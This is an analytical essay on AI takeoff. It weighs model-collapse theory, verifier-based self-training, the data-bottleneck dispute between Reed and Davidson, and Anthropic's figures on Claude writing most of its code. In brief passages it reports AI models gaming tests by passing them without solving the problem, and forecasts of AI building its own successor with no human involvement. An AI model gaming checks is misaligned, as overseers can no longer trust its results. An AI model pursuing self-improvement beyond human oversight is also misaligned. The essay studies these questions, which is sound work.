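They then analyzed a much simpler case mathematically, in which each generation fits a linear equation to noisy points produced by the previous generation's equation. If new points replace old ones, the expected error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If new points replace old ones but each new set is larger than the last, the error grows with the logarithm of the number of generations. If all the points accumulate, the i-th generation adds an error proportional to 1/i², and the total never exceeds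 about 1.65 times the error of the first generation.

A limit on the error means only that the models don't keep getting worse. An intelligence explosion would require them to get better, and accumulating data alone gives no reason to expect that.

The original stories made up half of the second model's training data, a third of the third model's and a quarter of the fourth's. The share of outside data therefore approached zero, which Zenil had treated as the cause of collapse, yet the language models did not collapse.

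### How much outside data is enough

Zenil has since rewritten the paper with two colleagues. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, use a simple model to work out how quickly outside data correct an initial error. Let P be the true distribution of the data, meaning how often each possible text occurs, and let Q_t be the distribution that the model has learned after t generations. A fraction α_t (alpha) of the next training set comes from outside, and the model writes the rest. If the next model learns this mixture exactly, then

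Q_(t+1) = α_t · P + (1 − α_t) · Q_t

Subtracting P from both sides shows that each generation multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α_t. After n generations, the fraction of the initial error that remains is

(1 − α_0) × (1 − α_1) × … × (1 − α_(n−1))

The table compares three schedules for the outside share.

| Outside share, α_t | First generation | Twentieth generation | Initial error left after 20 generations | Initial error left in the long run |
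|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 12% | None |
| 1/(t+2) | 50% | 4.8% | 4.8% | None |
| 1/(t+2)² | 25% | 0.2% | 52% | Half |

If a constant 10% of the training data comes from outside, the error left after 20 generations is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 12% of the initial error. If the outside share is instead 1/(t+2), with t starting at 0, the error is multiplied by 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 1/(n+1) of the initial error after n generations. By the 99th generation, only 1% of the training data comes from outside, but only 1% of the initial error is left. For the first 33 generations, this shrinking share removes more of the error in total than a constant 10% does, because it starts at 1/2.

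If the share of outside data is 1/(t+2)², the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and their product never falls below one half. The share shrinks too quickly for the outside data to remove the whole error. Whether they can remove it depends on the sum of all the shares. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, which is enough, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never reaches 0.65.

The calculation covers only the initial error, but real training adds new errors in every generation. Zenil's February 2026 version used this to argue that a model with a vanishing share of outside data would drift ever further from the truth. That happens if every generation adds an error of the same size. On the 1/(t+2) schedule, the expected squared error would grow by about a third of one generation's error each generation. But if the training sets grow in step with the number of generations, random errors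 shrink and the total stays limited. This agrees with what Gerstgrasser and colleagues found when they let data accumulate. A vanishing share of outside data therefore does not by itself cause collapse.

### Can computation create information?

An older and simpler argument reaches the same conclusion as Hackaday's. A model computes its output from its training data, and computation can't create information, so the model can't learn anything from its output that wasn't already in the data.

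The theorem behind this is the data-processing inequality. Suppose that Y depends on X, and that Z depends on X only through Y. For example, X could be a street, Y a blurred photograph of it, and Z a sharpened version of the photograph. The theorem states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Sharpening a blurred photo can make a number plate easier to read, but it can't recover a digit that the blur removed completely. Similarly, if a model has lost a fact, a successor trained only on its output can't learn that fact.

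The inequality doesn't limit how much use someone can make of the information they have. As Zenil and colleagues write in the new version, "Formal information conservation sets a ceiling; it does not choose an empirical method." A large number determines its prime factors, so in this sense the factors add no information, but finding them may take a huge amount of computing. The rules of Go likewise determine which moves are best, and AlphaGo Zero became superhuman by working out some of the rules' consequences.

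They illustrate this with sequences of zeros and ones, each generated by a hidden rule. Several programs saw the first 16 digits of a sequence and had to predict the next 64. A small neural network that learned only from those 16 digits got 54% right, little better than guessing. A program that searched thousands of possible rules and averaged the predictions of those that fitted the same 16 digits got 75% right. The search had a large advantage, though, because the correct rule was among those it searched.

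The theorem also requires that Z have no other connection to X. If a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the result depends on what the program does as well as on what the model believed. Training a successor on that result gives it information that its predecessor may not have had.

### From a theorem about self-training to a claim about autonomy

Zenil had already limited his theorem in the February version, where he wrote, "The results do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse." He excluded systems with a persistent outside signal, such as fixed rules, an independent measure of success or a formal verifier. Hackaday mentioned the need for "external anchoring", but took it to mean human writing. A commenter there objected that a model could also learn from sensors and formal verification.

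Web Directions blames this on the people who popularised the paper, but the paper had a mismatch too. To get from self-training to the Singularity, Zenil assumed that a self-improving AI would become autonomous, and argued that "Such autonomy implicitly entails a regime in which exogenous signal becomes negligible". But an AI can work without people and still receive plenty of information from outside itself. For example, a robot chemist that runs experiments all night without human supervision can still learn from the results that its predictions were wrong.

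In the rewritten version, Zenil and colleagues distinguish autonomy from what they call endogenisation, in which a model's training targets, evidence and judges all come from the model itself. "The problem is not that humans have left the loop", they write. They also withdraw as too strong their earlier claims that each generation needs a fixed minimum share of outside data and that a built-in preference for short computer programs would let a system get around the data-processing inequality. Such a preference may help a system find a rule that fits its data, but the rule may still be wrong.

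Their main argument is now that "Closed-loop distribution matching is not itself an improvement operator". A model that imitates its predecessor perfectly is only as good as its predecessor. An imperfect imitation will differ, but nothing in its training makes the difference more likely to be an improvement. This is a better argument than collapse because it holds even if the models never deteriorate. It also applies to the accumulation experiment, where the goal was still to imitate the data.

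According to Zenil and colleagues, a self-improving system needs a way to propose changes and an independent way to test them. They don't require a particular design, and a neural network that did both would qualify. They also write that leading developers have begun to add such methods, and that the resulting models are "no longer purely statistical LLMs". If so, the argument against pure self-training does not directly apply to those models.

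### How a check makes synthetic data useful

Most methods that developers call self-improvement involve some selection or testing. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods and defines self-improvement as an automated process that may still use outside verifiers, teacher models and other tools. Web Directions calls the closed loop in Zenil's theorem "a system nobody is building".

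Suppose a model solves 20% of one kind of programming problem. A test suite accepts 95% of correct programs, but also 10% of wrong ones because its tests are incomplete. Out of 1,000 attempts, 200 are correct and 190 of those pass. Of the 800 wrong programs, 80 pass. About 70% of the 270 programs that pass are correct, although the model wrote all of them. If the next model learns to match that success rate, about 96% of its programs that pass the same tests will be correct.

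Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 9.5, the ratio of the two acceptance rates. If the check accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the model would stay at 20% correct, as it would without any check. Selection also fails if the model never writes a correct program, because even a perfect check would have no good examples to pass on.

This is the idea behind reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For a coding problem, the verifier can be a set of tests that run the program. For a mathematical proof, it can be a program that checks every step. When an AI proposes a change to a training procedure, researchers can train small models with and without the change and measure the difference. All of these methods use AI-generated material, but they evaluate it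 with a test that doesn't depend on the model's own judgment.

Models can also select human writing. To build FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web text, researchers had one of Meta's Llama models rate pages for educational value, then trained a smaller program to do the same at scale. Yang and colleagues report that models trained on the selected pages scored 12% higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Similar filtering for another collection, DCLM, let a 7-billion-parameter model match earlier results with 40% less compute. Although a model selected the text, people had written most of it, so the material still came from outside the model.

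In Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs*, Shumailov says that the deterioration he and his colleagues found is unlikely to affect users of commercial models, because companies check their data carefully and would notice problems early. He expects more trouble for people who build small models on their own.

Checks can also fail. A model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, and a proof checker can approve a correct proof of the wrong statement. If the verifier is a model that learns from the output it is supposed to judge, the system begins to learn from its own output again. Even a separate verifier may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Zenil and colleagues compared how language models predicted simple digit sequences and found that, in one respect, models from the same developer family made more similar errors than unrelated models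 did. They chose this test after seeing other results and call the finding exploratory.

### Where self-training works and where it stalls

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies R-Zero, a method that trains a model on its own answers without an outside check. One copy of the model writes mathematics questions and another answers them. The answering copy tries each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The question-writing copy gets the highest reward when about half of the attempts give that answer, which encourages it to write questions that are neither too easy nor too hard.

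Wang and colleagues ran this method for 15 rounds on a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. Accuracy, measured on problems with known answers, rose until the fourth round, levelled off, and declined from the ninth.

The early gains show that a model can learn something from its own output. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes over many different wrong answers, the most common answer will usually be right, so training the model towards that answer makes it more reliable. This is compatible with the data-processing inequality, because the training makes better use of information already in the model.

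Zenil's argument would predict the later decline. Once most of the model's attempts agree with the majority, it learns little more from voting, and where the majority is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. Wang and colleagues measured how much was new in each round by training a small model on the previous round's questions and answers and testing how well it predicted the next ones. Almost nothing was new by the third round, one round before accuracy peaked. They found the same pattern with five other methods. They propose giving more weight to unfamiliar examples and stopping when two rounds in a row add little, after which training can continue on outside data.

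*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states more generally that current self-improvement "consistently saturates". Its evidence includes models that usually stop improving their own text after a few attempts, and models that fail to correct their own errors. These results concern a model's ability to judge itself, and don't show that training also stalls when tests, proof checkers or experiments supply the judgement. The paper treats model collapse as a separate problem that would affect even a system with perfect knowledge of itself.

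Zenil and colleagues compared the two situations directly, using hidden rules like those in their prediction experiment. A program started with eight digits of a sequence. In each of 14 rounds, it chose a rule that fitted the digits it had and then added one more digit.

| Where each new digit came from | Later digits predicted correctly | Hidden rules identified |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own current rule | 54% | 1 of 48 |
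| The true sequence, at a random position | 99% | 42 of 48 |
| The true sequence, at the position the program was least sure of | 100% | 48 of 48 |

All three versions always matched the digits they had accepted, so a program that checked only its own consistency couldn't have distinguished success from failure. The version that chose its own questions also learned fastest. It identified the rule after about five rounds on average, compared with seven for random positions. A more capable system may improve faster by choosing better tests.

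The experiment makes outside checks look stronger than many are. Its "verifier" supplied the correct digit, while a test suite usually reports only that a program failed. The result was also close to guaranteed, because the closed version never had enough information to find the right rule. There were 11,250 possible rules, and eight binary digits can distinguish at most 256 possibilities.

### The takeoff stories that collapse refutes

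The collapse research is strong evidence against one version of a fast takeoff, in which a company trains a model on the internet, has it generate a much larger body of text, trains a successor on that text, and repeats this without selecting or testing the output. The successors would at best stay about as good as the first model, and they would get worse if each new collection of text replaced the last. Training several models on one another's output wouldn't help much, because they would still have no way to correct errors they shared.

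A less extreme version, in which a model judges its own output, works somewhat better. It can produce real gains, but in the experiments by Wang and colleagues the gains stopped within a few rounds. Anyone who expects this method alone to cause an intelligence explosion has to explain why a larger model would not also run out of things to learn from itself.

Neither result rules out a takeoff in which models learn from synthetic data that something else has checked. A critic of this scenario would have to show that the available checks are too few, too slow or too easy to cheat for the skills that AI research requires. Coding is one of those skills, and programs are among the easiest things to test. A proof about unchecked output gives no evidence about whether good checks exist outside coding and mathematics.

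Collapse also gives no direct reason to expect slow progress on algorithms. Suppose automated researchers invent a network design that learns twice as much from the same text. Their company can train the new design on the human-written data it already has. Even if AI had done all the research, none of the training data would come from the previous model, so α would be 1 in Zenil's notation. The researchers could confirm the improvement by measuring how well the new model predicts human text it has not seen.

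Poor data could still slow this work indirectly by making the automated researchers less capable. Showing this would require evidence about how well models trained on checked synthetic data do research.

The theorem applies even less to hardware. An AI that designs a faster chip lets a company do more computing, and engineers can measure the chip's speed whether or not the AI has trained on its own output.

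## The argument that automated researchers would lack data from the world

Computers can test a program or check a proof, but they have no comparable way to check whether a product would sell or a campaign would win an election. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that automating AI research would therefore not quickly produce AI that surpasses people at everything. He expects such AI to arrive only as companies deploy their models across the economy.

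He is responding to a common expectation that AI that masters AI research will soon master everything else. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that perhaps nothing is as significant as using AI to speed up AI research. In the scenario *AI 2027*, systems become far better than the best humans at every cognitive task within a year of AI taking over all coding. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra has described an extreme version, in which technologies that would have taken people centuries arrive within months, weeks or even days.

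Reed also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. That forecast is about AI research. To conclude that AI could also run a large company or cure Alzheimer's disease, one must assume that other skills would follow easily, and Reed disputes that assumption.

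### Practice without a record

Reed gives the example of AI that outscores Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but keeps losing at noughts and crosses. He infers from this unevenness that models become good at what they practise. They now do much of their practice in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. Mechanize, which builds these environments, says each one takes an engineer a week and fixes a single failure seen in a leading model. Reed argues that if this training carried over well from one skill to another, companies would have shown it by now.

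Most fields also have no record of the work itself. The internet is full of advice about negotiating, but it doesn't contain the steps and outcomes of millions of negotiations. Code is the main exception, because the text that programmers leave behind is the work. For most other tasks, Reed writes, current training is like teaching AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, from chess commentary instead of chess games.

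A natural reply is that future models will have better sample efficiency, so they will need less data to learn a skill. Reed answers that even a thousandfold improvement can't help where no relevant data exist. He also doubts that sample efficiency has improved much so far. Epoch AI similarly thinks that better data may account for most of what researchers have measured as progress in algorithms.

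Reed also argues that the automated researchers could not simulate the data they lack. They would have trouble telling whether a new model had improved at a task they didn't understand, so they would end up raising its benchmark scores instead. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He cites SWE-bench, a test of software repair, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. However, this example comes from coding, which he treats as an exception, and a company can ask its own engineers to review code.

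His more speculative reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want through what they choose, so some of the data don't exist until someone offers a product for sale, and even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not generate them. But human entrepreneurs don't have these data in advance either, so an AI would only have to learn faster than they do from the same sales to surpass them. The point about markets shows that an AI couldn't perfect such skills inside a data centre, but how long it would then need to learn them from real sales depends on its sample efficiency.

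### Chess and driving

People who expect rapid progress often point to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Fabius Maximus' blog post *Machines take another big step to superintelligence* did so in 2017, the week DeepMind announced the program. AlphaZero mastered chess after four hours of training, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article that includes interviews with people on both sides of this dispute.

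AlphaZero had the exact rules, so its practice games were real games of chess. Each game took very little compute, so it could play tens of millions of them. At the end of every game the rules determined the winner, so no one had to judge.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists known for arguing that AI will transform society slowly. In a slide presentation, *AI Normal Technology*, Narayanan states that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing. He and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero. According to Transformer's account of their case study, self-driving cars developed along a similar path but took decades, because safety and practical constraints limited how quickly each version could learn from the last. Prospect, a British magazine, reports that they also cite the many unusual situations that arise on the road.

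The table applies the same comparison to AI research and to running a company.

| Skill | How closely practice can match the real thing | Cost of one attempt | How clear the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Exactly | A moment of computing | Certain when the game ends |
| Improving how AI models train | Exactly for small models, less so for the largest | Computing time, from minutes to months | Measurable, though benchmark scores can mislead |
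| Driving | Partly, since simulators miss some of what happens on roads | Little in a simulator; time and risk on the road | Crashes are obvious, poor judgement less so |
| Running a company | Poorly, since customers and rivals are hard to predict | Money, and months or years | Slow to appear and mixed with luck |

AI research is harder to practise than chess, but much easier than the last two. So AlphaZero's success is better evidence that AI could teach itself parts of AI research than that it could teach itself to run a company.

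### A learner that needs little data

In September 2026, Forethought published the most detailed reply, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, by its senior research fellow Tom Davidson. He distinguishes a trained network from the learning algorithm that produced it. The algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, though a network that has learned chess can't play Go. Researchers developed the transformer design for text and later found that it also worked for images, sound and controlling robots. People also learn string theory with a brain that evolved for life on the savannah.

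In Davidson's scenario, automated researchers first become extremely good at AI research inside a data centre. They then develop a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, perhaps by training networks differently or by letting a model build up knowledge as it works. The company needs data about other jobs only after that. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the company would have more than 300 years of experience to train on. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

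This estimate depends on employers agreeing to share their data, which many now refuse to do. Davidson expects them to accept deals in which an AI trained on a company's data works only for that company.

If he is right about the algorithm, Reed's point about nonexistent data is much weaker. The AI could learn a job from its first weeks of doing it, as a new employee does, so it wouldn't need to know the job before it was deployed.

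Current models learn from data far less efficiently than people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person has heard and read about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even if the teenager's first 16 years of life count as training.

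Larger models won't close the gap. In the standard equation for a language model's error, one term shrinks as the model grows and another shrinks as the data grow. Enlarging the model can remove only the first, so by Patel's calculation even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data as before. Matching people would require a different way of learning. Patel thinks one exists, because the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is too small to hold what a network learns in training. He infers that evolution must have supplied good settings for learning instead of knowledge.

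People are therefore better evidence for Davidson's argument than AlphaZero is. AlphaZero's algorithm transferred from one game to another, which shows that a learning algorithm can be general. But it needed millions of practice games each time, and every game had exact rules and a clear winner, so it doesn't show that a general algorithm can learn from a few messy examples. People can learn that way, but this doesn't show how hard it would be for automated researchers to discover how to do it.

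Reed anticipated this reply. He asks how researchers shut in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on, which evolution had. Davidson answers that evolution produced abilities like mathematics without selecting for them, whereas a company could aim for transfer to new tasks and measure it. The company could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and check it on a few real jobs.

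### The people who build the practice tasks

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which produces training data for several leading AI companies in the form of reinforcement learning environments. He told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise holds the work back. One of his projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Designing the tasks requires experts in such attacks, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He also thinks that recording experts at their jobs would produce material too unstructured for current training methods, and that rushing produces "slop".

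Davidson is more confident that money will solve the problem. AI companies' spending on outside data has risen over two years to billions of dollars annually, and they probably spend billions more producing data themselves.

McIntyre's account supports Reed's view of the present. It also counts against Davidson's figure of four months of recordings, unless a better learning algorithm is developed first. But it describes a shortage of human experts, and automated researchers might be able to do the experts' work. This seems plausible in McIntyre's example, since attacking a model is digital work and a computer can often check whether an attack succeeded. It's harder to see how automated researchers would replace an experienced surgeon or diplomat.

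### When only research ability accelerates

Reed and Davidson disagree mainly about skills outside AI research. A model by Cunningham and colleagues separates these skills from the feedback loop. In the model, narrow capability is whatever helps to improve algorithms, and broad capability is whatever raises economic output. Better algorithms can increase both, but only narrow capability contributes to the next round of research. The condition for efficiency to accelerate is the same as before, with narrow capability in place of research labour. With the earlier illustrative numbers, the strengths of the loops still add up to 1.2, more than the required 1, so AI research speeds up. Broad capability isn't part of the condition, so the total would be the same even if the AI were useless at law, medicine and driving.

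Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on the total after adding one more number, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity. It measures how the link from efficiency to broad capability changes as efficiency rises. The superelasticity is zero if the link stays equally strong, in which case broad capability accelerates too, and negative if the link weakens. With a total of 1.2 before this addition, the superelasticity has to stay above −0.2, so the link can weaken by at most 13% each time efficiency doubles.

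Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency improves broad capability 20% less than the one before, because each advance in algorithms does less for tasks that lack data. After ten doublings, efficiency would be growing four times as fast as at the start, but broad capability would be growing less than half as fast. A company's own measurements could then show an intelligence explosion while its models improved more and more slowly at most jobs.

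Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the superelasticity for AI capability in general is close to zero. They note that each tenfold increase in training compute has added a similar number of points to an index of benchmark results. This can't settle the dispute, because Reed's objection is that benchmark scores may rise without a matching improvement outside the lab. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it to affect mathematics and games as well as software. They add that a system optimizing for benchmark scores might discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm that turns narrow progress into broad progress, which is close to what Davidson expects.

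Reed's argument is a good one against the claim that general superintelligence would quickly emerge from an isolated data centre, but it is much weaker against the claim that AI research itself would accelerate. As Chan and colleagues point out, AI agents can quickly test whether a change to an AI system helps, while advances in fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. Reed accepts that companies like Anthropic use their own AI for coding, so they already have real use to learn from.

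Reed's argument does not support his suggestion that policymakers may be wrong to focus on automated AI research and on models that companies use only internally. Chan and colleagues name hacking as a field where AI could become superhuman long before it is superhuman in general. A narrow acceleration could therefore be dangerous even if Reed is right about everything else.

### Does AI research lack data too?

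In an interview with Transformer, Reed made a further claim that does concern the loop: a lack of data would slow an intelligence explosion because AI needs that data to master research in the first place. Besides writing code, researchers design experiments, coordinate dozens of projects, keep enormous computing clusters running, and judge which ideas are worth pursuing, a skill they call research taste. Much of the knowledge this work requires exists only in people's heads. Reed expects automated researchers to be especially poor at inventing new paradigms, which Davidson's scenario relies on them to do.

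One of his examples is a reason to expect delays in the chip technology loop, not in the software loop. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, and suspects that a company would need months of recordings before it could start learning how to use them. Research taste is more relevant to the software loop, because automated researchers would need it to improve software.

Davidson concedes that there is plenty of data on coding but little that demonstrates good research taste. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of AI research. He thinks this could significantly delay the automation of that research. But an AI company, unlike one trying to automate surgery, can watch its models fail at the actual job and produce training material for each weakness.

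He also expects data problems to slow the explosion once it has begun. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles, answers and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, there would be no such writing at first, and later models might understand the new design less well than the transformer until AI had written enough about it. Companies also now improve their data partly by paying experts for demonstrations. Once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to create better examples than any it has seen, by thinking for longer or by setting itself harder problems.

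Davidson would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. He argues that they would slow each step by about the same proportion, so each step could still take less time than the one before. In the growth equation, this would lower the constant δ and leave r unchanged. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, AI research reaches ten times its current pace after 17 months. That would become about 26 months if every step took 50% longer, and 34 months if every step took twice as long.

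His reply fails if each improvement in data takes proportionally more work than the last, which would act like a higher β and could push r below 1. Past estimates of r can't rule this out because they come from a period when developers could draw on human writing and expertise. If Epoch AI is right about data quality, much of the progress measured in that period may have depended on these sources.

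### Forecasting as a test

Since Reed published his essay, AI has done well in at least one field other than coding and mathematics, which is forecasting. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests on questions about politics, business and other current events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team trailed by 20 points per question. The gap fell to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and to 0.26 by summer, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI.

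Other contests gave similar results. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a probable tie on the institute's own benchmark. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew his view from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. When he wrote, AI held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and machines.

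These results count against a strict version of Reed's argument, in which AI improves quickly only at coding and similar work. General-purpose models did fairly well even without much specialised training. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Anthropic's Claude models, combined with a news search service, came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring 2026 cup.

Forecasting is an unusually favourable case, though. Most of the evidence a forecaster uses is in writing, and every question eventually gets a correct answer. The AI forecasters also had up-to-date news, so they were still getting data from the world. And they only had to predict events, whereas a manager has to act and deal with the consequences.

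Some of them also had help from markets, because ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, includes questions for which forecasters can see a market price. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. This fits Reed's view that markets contain information that is hard to get elsewhere. It doesn't show that AI is worse than people at finding that information, because the human superforecasters didn't clearly beat the price either.

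### Experiments on transfer

AlphaZero and the forecasting results leave open the main question, whether automated researchers could use digital tasks to find a learning algorithm that works well on everything else. Davidson suggests testing this directly by taking sample-efficient methods developed on coding and mathematics and trying them on general computer use, the online game *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and convoluted government computer systems.

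In a fair test, researchers would finalize the learning algorithm before anyone tried it on the new tasks. They would then give it and an older algorithm the same small amounts of data from each task, and compare how much each needed to perform as well as a trained person. Testing only whether a network trained on code can already do accounting would not address the disagreement, since Davidson agrees that trained networks transfer poorly.

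The tasks would also have to include some that computers can't easily score. Davidson thinks success across very different digital tasks would be strong evidence of success in the physical world, but Reed could reply that all those tasks can be checked quickly and reliably. Controlling an unfamiliar robot arm would be a good addition because, as Patel notes, people can learn it within hours. Selling a real product would be another, because the result depends on customers whom nobody has simulated.

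A separate experiment could show how much sample efficiency has improved so far by training an old algorithm on new data and a new algorithm on old data, to see which change accounts for more of the progress. A commenter on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggested studying data efficiency and generalisation on the real tasks that AI would have to take over.

Repeating the transfer test on several generations of algorithms would measure how much efficiency gains contribute to broad capability. If each generation reduced the data needed for selling or robotics by about as much as for coding, Davidson's scenario would become much more plausible. If the gains outside coding kept shrinking while those in coding continued, AI research could speed up dramatically without soon leading to general superintelligence.

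## Code written by AI at Anthropic, and AI agents that fail at research

Reed and Davidson disagree about what would happen after AI took over AI research. Other people argue about whether the takeover has begun. In June 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its own work its Claude models do, and suggested that AI could build its own successor sooner than most institutions expect. In August, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere reported that AI agents had failed at two real research projects. Anthropic's figures make an intelligence explosion look close and the agents' failures make it look distant, but the two results measure different parts of a researcher's job.

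### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but that its internal figures point towards it.

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was a few per cent. The 80% figure is probably a little low, since the company can't trace every line that Claude wrote. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the measure counts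 lines regardless of quality.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it later withheld from the public, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

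Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI, and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These multiples depend on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic points out that they don't mean it can train its real models 52 times faster.

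Anthropic also tested models' judgement. It picked 129 moments from records of researchers working with Claude at which the researcher had set off on a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

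The comparison favored the models because the human choices had already turned out badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both rates held in general, Mythos Preview would match the researchers overall only if about two thirds of their decisions turned out badly. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone.

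The last piece of evidence is a research project in which Anthropic had a team of Claude agents research how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The strong model's performance can range from no better than its supervisor's to as good as if it had trained on correct answers. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23% of that gap. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules.

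### From code to research progress

The table sorts these figures by what they measure.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% of merged code | Who types the code | How much of the research consists of typing code |
| 8 times the code per engineer | The volume of code | Whether the extra code is useful |
| 4 times the output, by staff's own estimate | Individual productivity | Whether models improve faster as a result |
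| A 52-fold speed-up of a training program | Speed at a task with a fixed goal | Choosing the goal |
| 64% of 129 decisions | Judgement about the next step | Ordinary decisions, and the choice of projects |
| 97% of the gap, against 23% | Progress on one research question | Choosing the question, and results at full scale |

An argument for a fast takeoff needs an estimate of how much faster AI improves because AI helps with the research. Anthropic has come closest to giving one in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

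Engineers can produce eight times as much code while research moves less than twice as fast, because code is only one part of the work. A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much the other parts matter. Suppose that a project takes one unit of time, and that AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated part now takes p/s. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

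1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 80% of the work becomes 10 times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the remaining 20% would take as long as before, so the project would run only 5 times as fast.

Here p is a share of the time, which can be very different from a share of the code. If writing code took up 30% of a project and AI made it 10 times faster, the whole project would run only about 1.4 times as fast, even if AI wrote every line. The August estimate puts a rough limit on p at Anthropic. If research runs less than twice as fast overall, and AI speeds up its part of the work tenfold, that part used to take less than 56% of the time.

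Anthropic itself cites Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. Claude now writes code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck, and employees have more ideas than the company can pursue. Waiting for experiments to finish also limits the speedup, however quickly the researchers think.

The law doesn't rule out a takeoff, because the share of the work that AI does can grow. The maximum speed-up is 5x when AI does 80% of the work, 10x at 90% and 20x at 95%, and there is no maximum with full automation. But if that share stops growing, better models bring the project closer to the limit and then add almost no further speed. For the acceleration to continue, each new model must take over more of the work that AI doesn't yet do.

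Similar arithmetic applies to the algorithms that AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI that helps with only one of two processes that training requires. As that process needs fewer resources, the other accounts for a growing share of the total, and progress stalls after what they call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up. Some of these improvements are also tightly limited; for example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

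### The critics, and Anthropic's answer

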